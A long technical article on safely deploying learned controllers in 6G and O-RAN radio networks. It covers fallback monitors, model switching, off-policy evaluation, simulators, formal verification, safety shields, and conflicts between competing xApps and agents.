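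His proposal borrows from a newer kind of handover. Phones and base stations exchange detailed settings in Layer 3 messages, which take time to prepare and process. Layer 2 can carry short commands alongside the data. In the handover procedure that 3GPP added in Release 18, the network uses Layer 3 to send a phone the settings for several possible cells in advance. When the time comes to move, a short Layer 2 command gives the number of the chosen cell. Kumar suggests that 6G could prepare models in the same way and use a short command to switch between them. He would reserve it for urgent corrections:

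| Action | Urgency | What a delay causes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the monitoring settings | Low | Monitoring uses old settings |
| Activate a validated model as planned | Moderate | The benefit arrives later |
| Switch models or return to an earlier one | High | A poor model keeps running |
| Fall back to a method without a model | Highest | The phone or base station may not reach a known state in time |

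Parts of such a path exist already. Under 3GPP's draft change, the network can activate some phone-side functions with short lower-layer commands, although others start automatically when the phone reports that they apply. Samsung has also proposed requirements for how long activating channel prediction may take, according to notes from a 2025 3GPP meeting. These would limit the time needed to switch a model on, but Kumar is mainly concerned with how long it takes to stop using one.

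A faster Layer 2 trigger would need protection against forged and repeated commands, because short lower-layer commands lack the protection against tampering that Layer 3 messages have. In two-sided compression, the phone and the base station must also switch together. If only the phone returns to the codebook, the base station's decoder receives a codebook entry it was not trained to decode. Kumar proposes that both sides share an identifier for the change and the time it takes effect, with a defined recovery state if either fails to confirm.

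Even a fast command may never arrive, so Kumar wants each side to keep a fallback that it can enter by itself after a timeout or when it detects a failure. This goes further than 3GPP's draft, under which a phone with an unsuitable model waits for the network. A phone that falls back by itself loses some performance for a while, but that seems acceptable because it no longer depends on a connection that may have failed.

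### Evidence that arrives late

Even the fastest switch back to the rules can't happen until there is evidence of a fault. Suppose a cell handles 200 calls an hour and normally drops 1% of them, or two an hour. A learned component then doubles the rate to four. An engineer might set the fallback to trigger at four drops an hour, but even at the normal rate, chance alone would produce four or more in about one hour in seven. A full day's count would make the change clear, with 96 drops instead of the usual 48, but by then 48 extra calls would have failed.

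More frequent measurements shorten the wait. In beam prediction, the phone can measure the beams that the model recommends, and the base station can track how often the model was right over the last *N* checks. If it checks every 40 ms and *N* is 20, the record covers 0.8 s. If the model's accuracy fell suddenly from 95% to 50%, the share of correct predictions in that record would, on average, drop below an 80% threshold after seven checks, or 280 ms. But each check requires the base station to transmit test signals that the model was supposed to make unnecessary, so Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between closer monitoring and the signalling saved.

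A model's performance can also improve when conditions no longer match those it was trained for. Huang and colleagues simulated a network whose conditions changed from those of small urban cells to those of large ones. The model trained for small cells could score higher after the change because the new radio channel was simpler, but switching to the model trained for large cells raised the score by about another 10%. A monitor that responds only to falling performance would not have triggered the switch. The researchers suggest also comparing the model's input data with its training data, which could reveal the new surroundings directly.

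Performance may also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. When someone carries a phone into a basement, its signal weakens and its channel becomes harder to predict, even for a good model. Falling back to the rules then gives up whatever advantage the model still has. A monitor that records signal strength alongside prediction accuracy can distinguish some of these cases from model failures.

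Belter and Głąbowski report that O-RAN's existing methods for handling conflicting applications may roll back a configuration only after performance has degraded. Simplex avoids much of this delay by monitoring the state of the system. In the load example, the monitor acts at 0.42, long before any cell is overloaded or any call drops. This requires engineers to know how quickly trouble develops and how much the fallback can correct. Without that knowledge, they may have to rely on a performance trigger.

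### Switching back and forth

A monitor that hands control to the rules must also decide when to hand it back. If it does so as soon as the load falls below 0.42, the learned controller may repeat the decision that raised the load, triggering the fallback again and restarting the cycle. Each switch may move the same phones between the same two cells, interrupting their service every time, even though either controller alone would have worked tolerably.

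A gap between the two thresholds reduces repeated switching. For example, the rule-based fallback could take over at a load of 0.42 and keep control until the load has fallen to 0.2. If the load has reached 0.6 by the time the fallback acts, it takes 37 steps to fall that far, and the network gets no benefit from the learned component during that time. The switching continues if the gap is too small, while a large gap keeps the fallback in control for most of the day. Huang and colleagues suggest margins of this kind for 3GPP's models, but regard their design as an open problem where radio conditions change quickly.

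Another remedy is a minimum time between switches. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) uses one in a system that decides between AI agents competing to set how a base station's capacity is divided. The agents act every 5 s, and the researchers allow about 1 s for observing the network. Writing a new division into the running base station took a median of 264.7 ms in 750 measurements. The researchers estimate the full loop delay at about 7 s and set the minimum time to 8 s, so each decision has taken effect before the next switch. Their software will not start an experiment if the minimum time is shorter than the estimated delay. A system that sends commands over E2 would need its own measurements, because these came from a method that writes settings to a file.

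A minimum time can do harm if it applies to switches in both directions. If the learned controller regains control and immediately drives the load towards the limit, an 8 s wait could outlast the time available for recovery. The wait should therefore delay only the return to the learned controller, so that the fallback can take over at any moment. An operator may also want to lock out the learned controller after, say, three takeovers in an hour, until an engineer has looked for the cause.

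### Rules for last year's network

The argument for a fallback depends on the old rules still working. Suppose a learned controller has run a group of cells for a year, during which the operator has added two sites and turned several antennas, and traffic has grown by a third. Nobody has retuned the old handover margins, because nobody has used them. Their good record dates from before these changes to the network.

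This can undermine the monitor as well as the rules. If fuller neighbouring cells reduce the fallback's maximum correction from 0.05 to 0.04 a step, the limit of the recoverable set falls from 0.625 to 0.5. With a delay of 3 steps, the monitor's trigger should then fall from 0.42 to 0.32. A monitor still set to 0.42 could hand over the cell at about 0.62, which is above the new limit, and the load would climb to overload even with the fallback working as designed.

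In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha recognise the same weakness in machines. A physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so a Simplex design made for the undamaged machine no longer works. They propose a more robust architecture that handles software and physical failures together. The equivalent in a radio network would be cautious rules that work tolerably across a wide range of traffic and site layouts, although they would probably perform worse than well-tuned rules on an ordinary day.

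*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid verifying the fallback in advance, using checks while the system is running to keep it safe even if neither controller has been proven safe. This suits a network that keeps changing, since a proof completed last year may no longer apply. But a check that looks ahead still needs a reasonable prediction of what the fallback would do to the current network, and an outdated prediction would leave the same problem as an outdated proof.

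Operators can also run a few cells on the fallback rules for an hour each week to check that the rules still work adequately and to collect current data for tuning them. Some of those hours would have to be busy ones, because nearly any rule can manage a cell when traffic is light.

### What the learned controller leaves behind

When the rules take over, they start with the queues, phone connections and settings that the learned controller created. Sha and colleagues warned in 1995 that a controller starting without information about the current state can cause "undesirable transients", or temporary disturbances while it adjusts.

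A proportional-fair scheduler, which ranks phones by the ratio of their current achievable rate to their recent average rate, can choose the wrong phone if its averages are out of date when it regains control. Suppose two phones could each receive 20 Mbit/s. Phone A has recently averaged 16 Mbit/s and phone B only 2, so their ratios are 1.25 and 10, and B should go next. But if the scheduler stopped updating its averages when the learned component took over, it may still hold old values of 5 for A and 10 for B. The ratios become 4 and 2, and the scheduler serves A, which has already had most of the capacity. The base station can prevent this with little computation by updating the averages in every slot, whichever controller makes the decisions.

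The offset used in link adaptation corrects itself quickly after the rules take over. If it rises by 0.1 dB after each successful block and falls by 0.9 dB after each failed one, an offset that starts 2 dB too high is corrected after three failures. An offset that starts 2 dB too low takes 20 successes to correct, or 10 ms for a phone that receives a block in every 0.5 ms slot.

Handover settings cause problems that last longer. A learned controller may have changed the margin between two cells so that 100 phones at the boundary now use the quieter one. If the fallback restores the old margin at once, many of those phones may move back together and overload the cell they left. If it keeps the new margin, the rules run with a setting that nobody tested them with. Moving the margin back in small steps keeps the phones from all moving at once, but leaves the cell with a mixture of old and new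 settings for several minutes. A policy that an rApp sent over A1 can also remain in force after the rApp stops, so the operator needs to withdraw it or give it an expiry time.

The learned component faces the same difficulty when it regains control, because the rules have changed the network in the meantime. Sha and colleagues' procedure for replacing a controller suits this step. The incoming controller first receives live measurements and any stored state, and computes its decisions without carrying them out. The system switches over once the incoming controller's output has settled, and can return to the old controller if the switch fails. There is time for this procedure when returning to the learned component but not in an emergency, so the fallback must already be running and up to date.

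## What can be shown before a component touches a live network?

A fallback limits the damage a learned component can do, but an operator also wants evidence before deployment that the component will rarely need it. This evidence can come from recorded data, simulation, laboratory tests or mathematical proof. Recorded data comes from the real network but shows only the results of actions taken under the old rules. In a simulator, the component can try any action, but only on an imitation of the network. A laboratory base station runs the real software, but with only a few phones. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions.

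### Held-out data

Developers normally test a trained model on held-out data, records they kept out of its training. This works well for a component that only makes predictions, such as one that forecasts a cell's load ten minutes ahead. The forecast doesn't change the load, so developers can check it against the load recorded later.

If developers divide the records at random between training and testing, a model can score well by remembering the neighbouring minute, because a cell's load at 18:01 is nearly the same as at 18:00. For *FAROS*, a system that adjusts radio capacity for groups of traffic, Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026) tested their forecasting method on parts of each recording that came after those used in training. To find out whether a model works at a new site, developers have to leave whole sites out of the training data and test on those.

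A controller is hard to test on recorded data because its actions would have changed the data. *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) points out that a controller trained on fixed records must cope with situations and actions that differ from those in the records. Developers can count how often a new controller agrees with the old rules, but high agreement shows only that it imitates them. Where the two disagree, the records don't contain the result of the new choice. Shadow mode, in which the operator records the controller's decisions without carrying them out, doesn't show those results either.

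### Weighting the log

Off-policy estimation tries to fill this gap by giving extra weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do. Suppose a log contains *N* decisions. In record *i*, the network was in state *xᵢ*, the old policy λ took action *aᵢ*, and the result was a loss δ*ᵢ*, for example 1 if the cell became congested and 0 if it didn't. The estimated average loss of a new policy π is:

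(1/*N*) Σ [π(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*) / λ(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)] δ*ᵢ*

Here π(*a*|*x*) and λ(*a*|*x*) are the probabilities that the new and old policies take action *a* in state *x*. If the new policy would always take an action that the old one took one time in five, each record of that action counts five times.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely took the action the new policy would take. Suppose a log has 10,000 decisions from similar conditions, and the new policy would always tilt the antenna down. Tilting down leads to congestion 20% of the time, but the engineers don't know this.

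| How often the old policy tilted down | Expected records of it | Weight of each record | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 5 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 14 percentage points |

In the second case, each congested record adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The log contains two such records on average, which gives the correct figure of 20%. But by chance, about one log in seven would contain none and give an estimate of 0%, and about one in seven would contain at least four and give 40% or more. If the old policy never tilted down, no record would contribute to the sum, and the estimate would be a perfect 0% however badly the new policy performed.

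Fixed rules cause this last problem because they always make the same choice in the same state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that methods that depend on randomness in the log become severely biased when there is none. The paper studies ranked lists, not radio.

Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, applied the weighting formula to 309,435 decisions from live 4G networks. In each decision, a rule had tilted an antenna up, tilted it down or, most often, left it unchanged. The researchers estimated the probability of each choice from two measurements, coverage and capacity. If the rule also responded to something else, a systematic choice could appear random in those estimates.

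The researchers trained one policy with the weighting formula and another with the direct method, in which a neural network learns to predict the loss from each action. On a test sample in which the three actions were equally common, the existing rule had a loss of −0.079, the weighted policy −0.104 and the direct policy −0.138, where negative losses are improvements. The weighted policy's lead over the rule was 0.025, less than the 0.034 by which its score typically varied between random divisions of the data. The direct policy's lead was about twice the variation in its own score. The direct method depends less on a few heavily weighted records, but its predictions are likely to be worst for rarely tried actions. All these scores are estimates from the log, since the researchers did not try the new policies on real antennas.

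The formula above also treats each decision separately. When one decision affects the next, the weights multiply across the sequence. If the old policy had a 20% chance of making each of the new policy's choices, it would make ten in a row about once in 10 million sequences.

An operator can prepare a better log by making the old policy vary its actions slightly before the new component is ready. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that the logging policy greatly affects accuracy even when the estimation formula stays the same. Trying every action equally often can give poor estimates, so the variation should favour actions the new policy is likely to choose. Varying the actions is a small experiment on subscribers, but the operator can keep it within limits it already trusts.

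### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator can show a result for any action, including those the old rules never took. A digital twin is a simulator that engineers match to a particular network's sites, antennas and traffic, and keep up to date with measurements. A controller can make millions of mistakes in a simulator without dropping a real call.

A controller trained in a simulator learns to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator treats handovers as instantaneous, while each real handover interrupts a phone's data for 50 ms. Moving a phone every second to whichever cell is better at that moment might raise its throughput by 3% in simulation. In the field, the phone would lose 5% of its time to interruptions, so its throughput would fall by about 2% overall.

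A simulator can also model the radio accurately but misrepresent the people using it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites research with digital twins in which simulator-trained policies got worse when the distribution of phones changed. A simulator where every command works also would not reveal software faults like the one described earlier, in which a base-station program acknowledged commands without carrying them out.

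Engineers can check a twin by running the old rules in it and comparing the results with the network's records. A close match shows the twin is accurate for the actions those rules took. It may still be wrong about actions they never took, which are the ones the operator needs to test. One remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the controller in many simulated networks under different conditions so that it can't depend on the details of one. This helps if the real network falls within the range of the simulated ones.

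### Test platforms and laboratory base stations

Developers need to know that a component's measurements arrive correctly and its commands take effect before they ask whether it makes good decisions. *A development and validation framework for AI/ML-driven rApps in open RAN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for checking this, led by ETRI, a South Korean research institute. The example is an energy-saving rApp that switches a cell off if a neural network's forecasts of the cell's load and number of phones fall below set thresholds. The researchers connected the rApp to a commercial emulator that imitated 12 cells and 50 pedestrians making voice calls.

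The platform converts measurements to common units and reporting intervals. It checks that each command refers to the right equipment and stays within the allowed range, then confirms that the cell changed state. Time-stamped logs link each measurement to the decision and the configuration change that followed. These checks could catch many of the faults between different vendors' products, such as a load figure in the wrong unit.

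Kim and colleagues' emulator test does not show that switching the cell off was a good decision. They did not compare the rApp with a simple rule or with a network that kept every cell on, and they left late, noisy and missing data to future work. The emulator also produced the neural network's training data, so the test could not show how well the forecasts would work on traffic unlike the emulator's.

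An O-RAN performance analyser runs scripted tests on xApps. It records each cell's load before and after an xApp starts, along with the processor time, memory and power used. If a misconfigured xApp sends too many phones to one cell, the load figures show it. The tests don't depend on how the xApp makes its decisions, so they work for both rules and neural networks, but they find only faults that the scripts trigger.

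A laboratory base station adds real radio software and real delays, such as the slow replies that O'Shea and colleagues measured on a live cell, but it cannot easily reproduce a crowd of 40,000 leaving a stadium.

### Proofs about neural networks

Unlike tests, which cover a sample of cases, a formal proof covers every case within stated limits. An engineer might want to prove that a neural network never outputs a request for more than 1.5 units of extra power, whatever the load and interference. One proof method, bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the neural network instead of single values.

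Consider a very small network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *y* − *x*)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the output can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5, even though the output never exceeds 1 because *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't both be positive. If the engineer halves the range of each input and repeats the calculation for the four resulting squares, the bound is 1 in every square, which proves the limit. But halving the ranges of 20 inputs would produce more than a million regions to check.

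Researchers have so far proved properties of neural networks with fairly narrow tasks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) lists proofs for networks that select antennas, predict traffic load and control transmit power. It adds a proof for a system that sends images by radio, with a certified limit of 0.128 on the error in the received image. The worst error in over-the-air tests was 0.082. If the tests met the proof's assumptions, the true worst case lies between these figures.

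Proving that service stays adequate for an hour requires a model of how the network responds, as well as proofs about the controller's individual outputs, because each action changes the network and therefore the controller's next input. Lu and colleagues report that direct verification of the neural networks in xApps is less developed than verification of simplified models.

In *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024) verified a simplified model of an energy-saving policy for three cells and nine phones. They used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities over every state a model can reach. Under the policy, cells with no phones to serve go on standby, and a phone can wake one if no active cell has room.

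On average, 2.27 of the three cells were on. Seven of the phones had at least about a 97% chance of connecting within 4 time units from any state in which they were waiting for service. The other two were guaranteed only about a 50% chance, even after 20 units. These two could reach only one cell, which covered six phones but had room for five. A designer could correct this before writing the xApp.

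However, the model contains no neural network. It assumes a learned component can supply the rates at which phones switch on and off, and doesn't cover what happens if those rates are wrong. The method also needs much more computation as the network grows. Each phone can be on or off and connected to one of three cells or none, which gives up to eight states. Nine phones can have up to 134 million combinations of states, although many can't occur, and every extra phone multiplies the number by up to eight. For larger networks, Metere and colleagues suggest sampling the model's behaviour, which gives approximate answers.

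### A decision tree as a stand-in

A decision tree is much easier to inspect than a neural network because it reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to check two controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Every 250 ms, each controller decides how much capacity to reserve for each of three services (mobile broadband, machine-type traffic and low-latency traffic) and which of three scheduling rules each service should use. One controller is trained for high broadband throughput, and the other to keep queues short for low-latency traffic.

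The tree uses measurements for one phone, such as its data rate, packets sent and queue length, to predict which service the phone belongs to. It does not copy the controller's decisions. The operator already knows the service, so the prediction serves only to test whether the controller still treats each service as it learned to in training. If low-latency phones have unusually long queues, the tree may mistake them for broadband phones. Its errors can therefore indicate that conditions have changed or that the controller is behaving differently.

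The data came from an emulated city network. The broadband controller had few samples, so the researchers used a generative model to increase them to 10,000. They trained the trees on less than 0.1% as many samples as the controllers had needed. The table shows the share of each service's phones that the trees identified correctly.

| Controller's aim | Broadband | Machine-type | Low-latency | All phones |
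|---|---|---|---|---|
| High broadband throughput | 81% | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| Short low-latency queues | 98% | 87% | 87% | 91% |

The tree's high accuracy shows only that the services produce distinguishable measurements, though Soundrarajan and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the controllers behave robustly. A controller that always left low-latency phones with queues twice the permitted length could pass if it had done the same in training.

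A single error is also hard to interpret. With ten phones and a check every 250 ms, a tree with 82% accuracy makes about seven errors a second in normal operation, so the operator would have to look for changes in the error rate. The researchers say the trees are fast enough for the near-real-time controller but give no measured running times. They acknowledge that the method checks consistency but provides no formal guarantee.

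Even if a tree did copy the controller's actions closely, a proof about the tree would not cover every decision the controller makes. Suppose the tree agreed with the controller, a neural network, in 99% of test cases, and engineers proved that the tree never gives emergency services less than 10% of capacity. At four decisions a second, the controller would make about 3,456 decisions a day that differed from the tree's, and the proof would not apply to them. Those decisions might be concentrated in unusual conditions, where mistakes matter most.

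*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this gap by deploying the stand-in itself. Its system, DeRAN, converts a learned xApp's policy into symbolic rules that then control the network, so any proof about the rules would apply to the component that runs. Developers still have to test whether the rules perform as well as the original policy, and the researchers tried them on a 5G testbed.

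### Constraints and shields

Constrained learning builds limits on latency, power or interference into a controller's training. According to Lu and colleagues, such methods typically meet their limits on average, and most reliably towards the end of training. A controller could therefore meet its latency limit on average over a day but exceed it every evening.

A shield checks each action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of every action in every state, then removes the actions whose risk is too high. In a simulated test where agents had to avoid lava, those with a shield had only a few accidents. An agent without one eventually scored reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

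Nobody has an exact model of a radio network, so the shield may have to learn an approximate one. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) uses one learned model to divide a cell's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming every 100 ms, and a second to predict the latency that each proposed division would cause. If the predicted latency exceeds a limit, SafeSlice substitutes the closest division that it predicts will be safe.

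In simulation, SafeSlice reduced violations of the latency limit by up to 93.24% compared with other learned controllers. Its latency model had a typical error of 4.42 ms on a scale from 0 to 50 ms, almost as large as the strictest limit of 5 ms. A division of resources with a predicted latency of 4 ms could easily cause 8 ms. SafeSlice did worse when the researchers tightened the limit after training, and they suggest this error as a possible reason.

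FAROS appears to do better, with no violations of its rules. Its controllers can keep, raise or lower the capacity for three groups of traffic, and can change the scheduler at the same time. A filter then removes actions that the rules prohibit in risky conditions and may choose a better one. Over 150,000 simulated decisions, 16.79% of the actions the controllers proposed were prohibited, but none of these were carried out. Eftekhari and colleagues stress that the filter achieved this, and that the controllers had not learned to avoid prohibited actions. For this reason, a reporting checklist in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both proposed and executed actions.

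Obeying the rules did not guarantee good service, as the results from risky starting conditions show.

| Controller | Average reward | Recovered within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with a simpler shield | 0.246 | 80.87% |
| Learned, with the FAROS filter | 0.278 | 90.56% |
| Fixed rule | 0.302 | 97.57% |

The fixed rule did best, but the researchers had matched it to the simulator's model, so it might not do as well elsewhere. The FAROS filter had a similar advantage because it ranks actions with the same model that the simulator uses to calculate their results. That model's main coefficients are assumptions, not radio measurements. The three traffic groups also don't compete for capacity, so raising one group's share never reduces the others'. Eftekhari and colleagues did not test O-RAN signalling or its delays.

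### What a test plan should vary

The FAROS results show why a test plan should include a simple rule for comparison. Without the fixed rule's recovery rate of 97.57%, a rate of 90.56% would look good. The comparison is fairest when every controller is tested on the same scenarios from the same starting points. Nagib and colleagues also varied the conditions, testing SafeSlice on familiar and unfamiliar traffic, each with the original latency limit and a stricter one.

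Test traffic should include sudden bursts as well as gradual changes. An energy-saving rApp may handle the slow decline in traffic on a weekday evening but fail when a full train arrives two minutes after the rApp has switched off the station's cell. The test plan should vary the burst's size and its timing within the control loop, and measure how long passengers wait for normal service.

Engineers can rerun the same scenarios with late and missing measurements, for example by delaying reports by one, two or five reporting periods, then removing 1%, 5% or 20% of them. If the software records a missing load figure as zero, the rApp may switch off a full cell because it appears empty. If the software repeats the last figure, a cell that fills up during the gap will still appear quiet.

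Developers can test how a component handles unfamiliar sites by training it on city-centre and suburban sites and testing it on a site beside a motorway. They should report the results for each site separately, because an average across sites can hide a serious failure at one of them, just as an average across a cell can hide worse performance for older phones.

These conditions also need testing in combination, since a late report may do no harm until a burst of traffic arrives. Five traffic patterns, four levels of delay, four levels of data loss and ten sites make 800 scenarios, or 16,000 runs if each scenario is run 20 times. At half an hour per run, the full set would take 333 days on a single laboratory base station. Engineers can instead run the full set in a simulator and repeat the worst few dozen in the laboratory. Any large difference between the two results may expose an error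 in the simulator.

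## What happens when several learned components act at once?

An energy saver and a load balancer can each pass a thorough test plan and still fail when an operator installs both. Each was tested in a network whose other settings stayed fixed or followed known rules. When they run together, one's actions change the conditions the other responds to.

*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicts between control functions to 4G, before O-RAN, when self-organising functions adjusted overlapping settings for different goals. A single vendor wrote them all, so it could list their interactions in advance. But in O-RAN, the applications can come from vendors that don't share their designs.

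### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. A load balancer may lower a cell's handover offset to move phones off a crowded cell, while a handover optimiser raises the same offset to prevent premature handovers. The later command overwrites the earlier one, and the first application receives no notice. It measures no improvement and sends its command again in the next loop, so the two can keep overwriting each other. But two applications can share a parameter without harm if each acts only when its measurement leaves its target range and some setting keeps both measurements in range.

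In an indirect conflict, two applications set different parameters that have the same effect. For example, antenna tilt and handover offset both move the boundary between two cells. If one application changes the tilt while another changes the offset, the boundary may move too far and more handovers may fail.

In an implicit conflict, one application undermines another's goal without a visible link between them. For example, an energy-saving application switches off one of a cell's frequency carriers, which reduces capacity. An application that protects service quality then measures a drop in throughput but can't identify the cause. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of an xApp that changes a cell's bandwidth, which affects how much capacity another xApp can divide among services.

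Whether a conflict counts as indirect or implicit depends on what the operator knows. The detector in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) uses tables that list which application sets each parameter, which parameters affect each performance measure, and which application is responsible for each measure. When performance falls after a parameter change, the detector classifies the conflict as indirect if the tables link the two and implicit if they don't. If an engineer then adds the missing link, the detector classifies the next occurrence as indirect.

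### An energy saver and a load balancer

The numbers in this example are invented. Three neighbouring cells, A, B and C, have loads of 20%, 55% and 60%. The energy saver switches A off when A's load is below 25%, and switches it back on when the load on B or C exceeds 80%. The load balancer moves phones off any cell whose load is above 70%.

Each application leaves the network stable when run alone, but together they produce a cycle. The balancer alone does nothing, because no cell is above 70%. The saver alone switches A off, A's phones connect to B, and B settles at 75%, below the saver's limit of 80%.

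| Step | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | The saver switches A off and its phones connect to B | Off | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | The balancer moves some of these phones from B to C | Off | 68% | 81% |
| 3 | The saver wakes A because C is above 80%, and A's phones return | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | The saver switches A off because its load is below 25% | Off | 75% | 60% |

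In step 2, the balancer moves phones that use 7% of B's capacity, which it estimates will leave B at 68% and C at 67%. But C is farther from these phones, so it encodes their data less densely, and they take up 21% of its capacity instead of 7%. If the cycle takes two minutes, it repeats 720 times a day, and some phones change cells three times per cycle.

The saver could avoid the cycle by switching A off only if B would stay below 70%. A would then remain on, and the operator would lose the energy saving. The saver's developer has to know the balancer's threshold to write this rule, and a learned balancer may not have a fixed one.

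### Measured losses

The best-known experiments on conflicts come from Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, a system that predicts conflicts before deployment. It runs each application alone in a test network, under several sets of conditions, and records how often the application chooses each setting and what performance follows. It then compares the records of two applications. One of its measures of the difference is:

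√[(1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x*]

Here *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the fractions of time that a quantity such as throughput was at or below *x* under the first and second applications, and *L* is the width of that quantity's range. The result is 0 if the two records are identical, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging it over the performance measures that matter to the operator gives a severity score for the pair of applications.

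The researchers tested this on Colosseum, a radio network emulator, with one base station and six phones in a setting modelled on part of Rome. Five xApps divided the cell's capacity among three services. Every 250 ms, each xApp chose a new division at random around its own average. The first xApp gave mobile broadband the most capacity. When it ran alongside one with a similar policy (severity 0.21), broadband throughput was 16.4% lower than when it ran alone. Alongside the xApp with the most different policy (severity 0.59), throughput was 31.8% lower. An earlier demonstration in the paper with the same pair showed a drop of about 50%. The other xApp in that pair was meant to save capacity, but the cell used more than when that xApp ran alone.

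If an operator limited severity to 0.5, the first xApp could run with three of the other four. At a limit of 0.25, it could run with only one, the other xApp in the pair that lost 16.4%. The scores also depend on which service the operator cares about. For low-latency traffic, none exceeded 0.02, because this traffic needed so little capacity that every policy served it well.

The five xApps drew their settings at random, so these losses show what opposing policies can do to a cell, but not how often commercial applications would oppose each other. The researchers also profiled three xApps trained by reinforcement learning towards the same goal. Their records were more similar, but the paper doesn't report how the trained xApps performed when run together.

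Profiling applications one at a time misses how they react to each other. In the three-cell example, the balancer would have an empty profile because it never acts when it runs alone. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) makes the broader point that such methods depend on the quality of their offline profiles and learned relationships. PACIFISTA can also test several applications together as if they were one, which would reveal the cycle if the test included loads that trigger it.

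*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes that PACIFISTA decides which applications may coexist but doesn't resolve individual conflicts between their commands while they run. Wadud and colleagues' survey describes several newer systems that do. One predicts what every combination of pending requests would do over the next 5 s, carries out the best combination and blocks the remaining requests for 5 s. Another tries 21 compromises between two requested power levels in a digital twin. If the twin's recent predictions have been poor, the system returns to the best action it has already evaluated. Most of this work uses simulators, and the survey found no common benchmark for comparing the results.

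### O-RAN's conflict mitigation and fixed priorities

Conflict mitigation is one of the functions of O-RAN's near-real-time controller. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) explains that the alliance's reports define the three types of conflict and outline procedures for detecting, resolving and avoiding them, but deliberately do not specify the algorithms. Separate reports cover the slower loops, where an operator's rules can accept one of several conflicting requests, reject them all or postpone a decision.

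The mitigation function can compare two commands for the same parameter before either takes effect. It can also catch an indirect conflict in advance if its tables link the two parameters. It can recognise an implicit conflict only after service has worsened for some subscribers. The procedures mainly cover applications on one controller. Wadud and colleagues' survey found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between controllers that manage neighbouring areas. It also found little work on conflicts between layers, where an xApp can contradict an rApp's policy before the rApp next updates that policy.

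The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to give every application a fixed rank, but the right order can change during the day. Ranking the load balancer above the energy saver makes sense at six in the evening, but at three in the morning it could keep a cell running for two phones. A fixed ranking also doesn't help in the three-cell example, because the saver and the balancer change different settings at different times, so the controller never has to choose between their commands.

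Some researchers replace ranks with bargaining. Each application scores the usefulness of every possible setting, and software picks the setting whose scores have the highest product. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 for the first application and 0.2 for the second, while another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.18 and 0.30, so the second setting wins. But if the first application falsely reports 0.2 instead of 0.6, the second product falls to 0.10 and the first setting wins. A vendor has a reason to misreport scores if its product looks better under the setting it favors, and Wadud and colleagues' survey found no radio network study with a mechanism that makes honest reporting the best strategy. One system described in the survey gives less weight to rApps whose past predictions proved wrong. In a simulation with 19 cells and seven rApps, this limited the influence of a failing rApp.

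### Two agents and an arbiter

*Taming the Agentic RAN* tests two opposing agents on running 5G software with a simulated radio link. One cell has 51 blocks of capacity in each slot and serves two phones, each with its own service and quota. The service agent raises the first phone's quota by two blocks when its packets take more than 18 ms to arrive, and the second phone's when its throughput falls below 8 Mbit/s. The efficiency agent controls a cap on the total. It lowers the cap by two blocks when the cell uses less than 72% of the cap and raises it by two when the cell uses more than 92%.

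The service agent creates spare capacity to keep delays short, while the efficiency agent treats it as waste. When the cap falls, delays grow and the service agent requests more capacity. Both agents follow simple rules so that any instability can be attributed to their interaction rather than to the quirks of a trained model.

Delay makes the problem worse. The loop delay of about 7 s is longer than the agents' 5 s period, so an agent can take two steps before it receives evidence of the first step's effect. With steps of two blocks, it then overshoots by four blocks. The researchers argue that if each agent's reaction also causes a larger one from the other, the settings never stabilize.

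Their remedy is an arbiter called AURA. Agents submit each change as a proposal, and the arbiter applies three checks:

- The quotas must add up to no more than the cap, and the first phone must keep a minimum quota.
- Nobody may have changed the same setting in the last 8 s.
- The change must be at least one block.

If proposals clash, restoring a service target comes first, then throughput, then efficiency.

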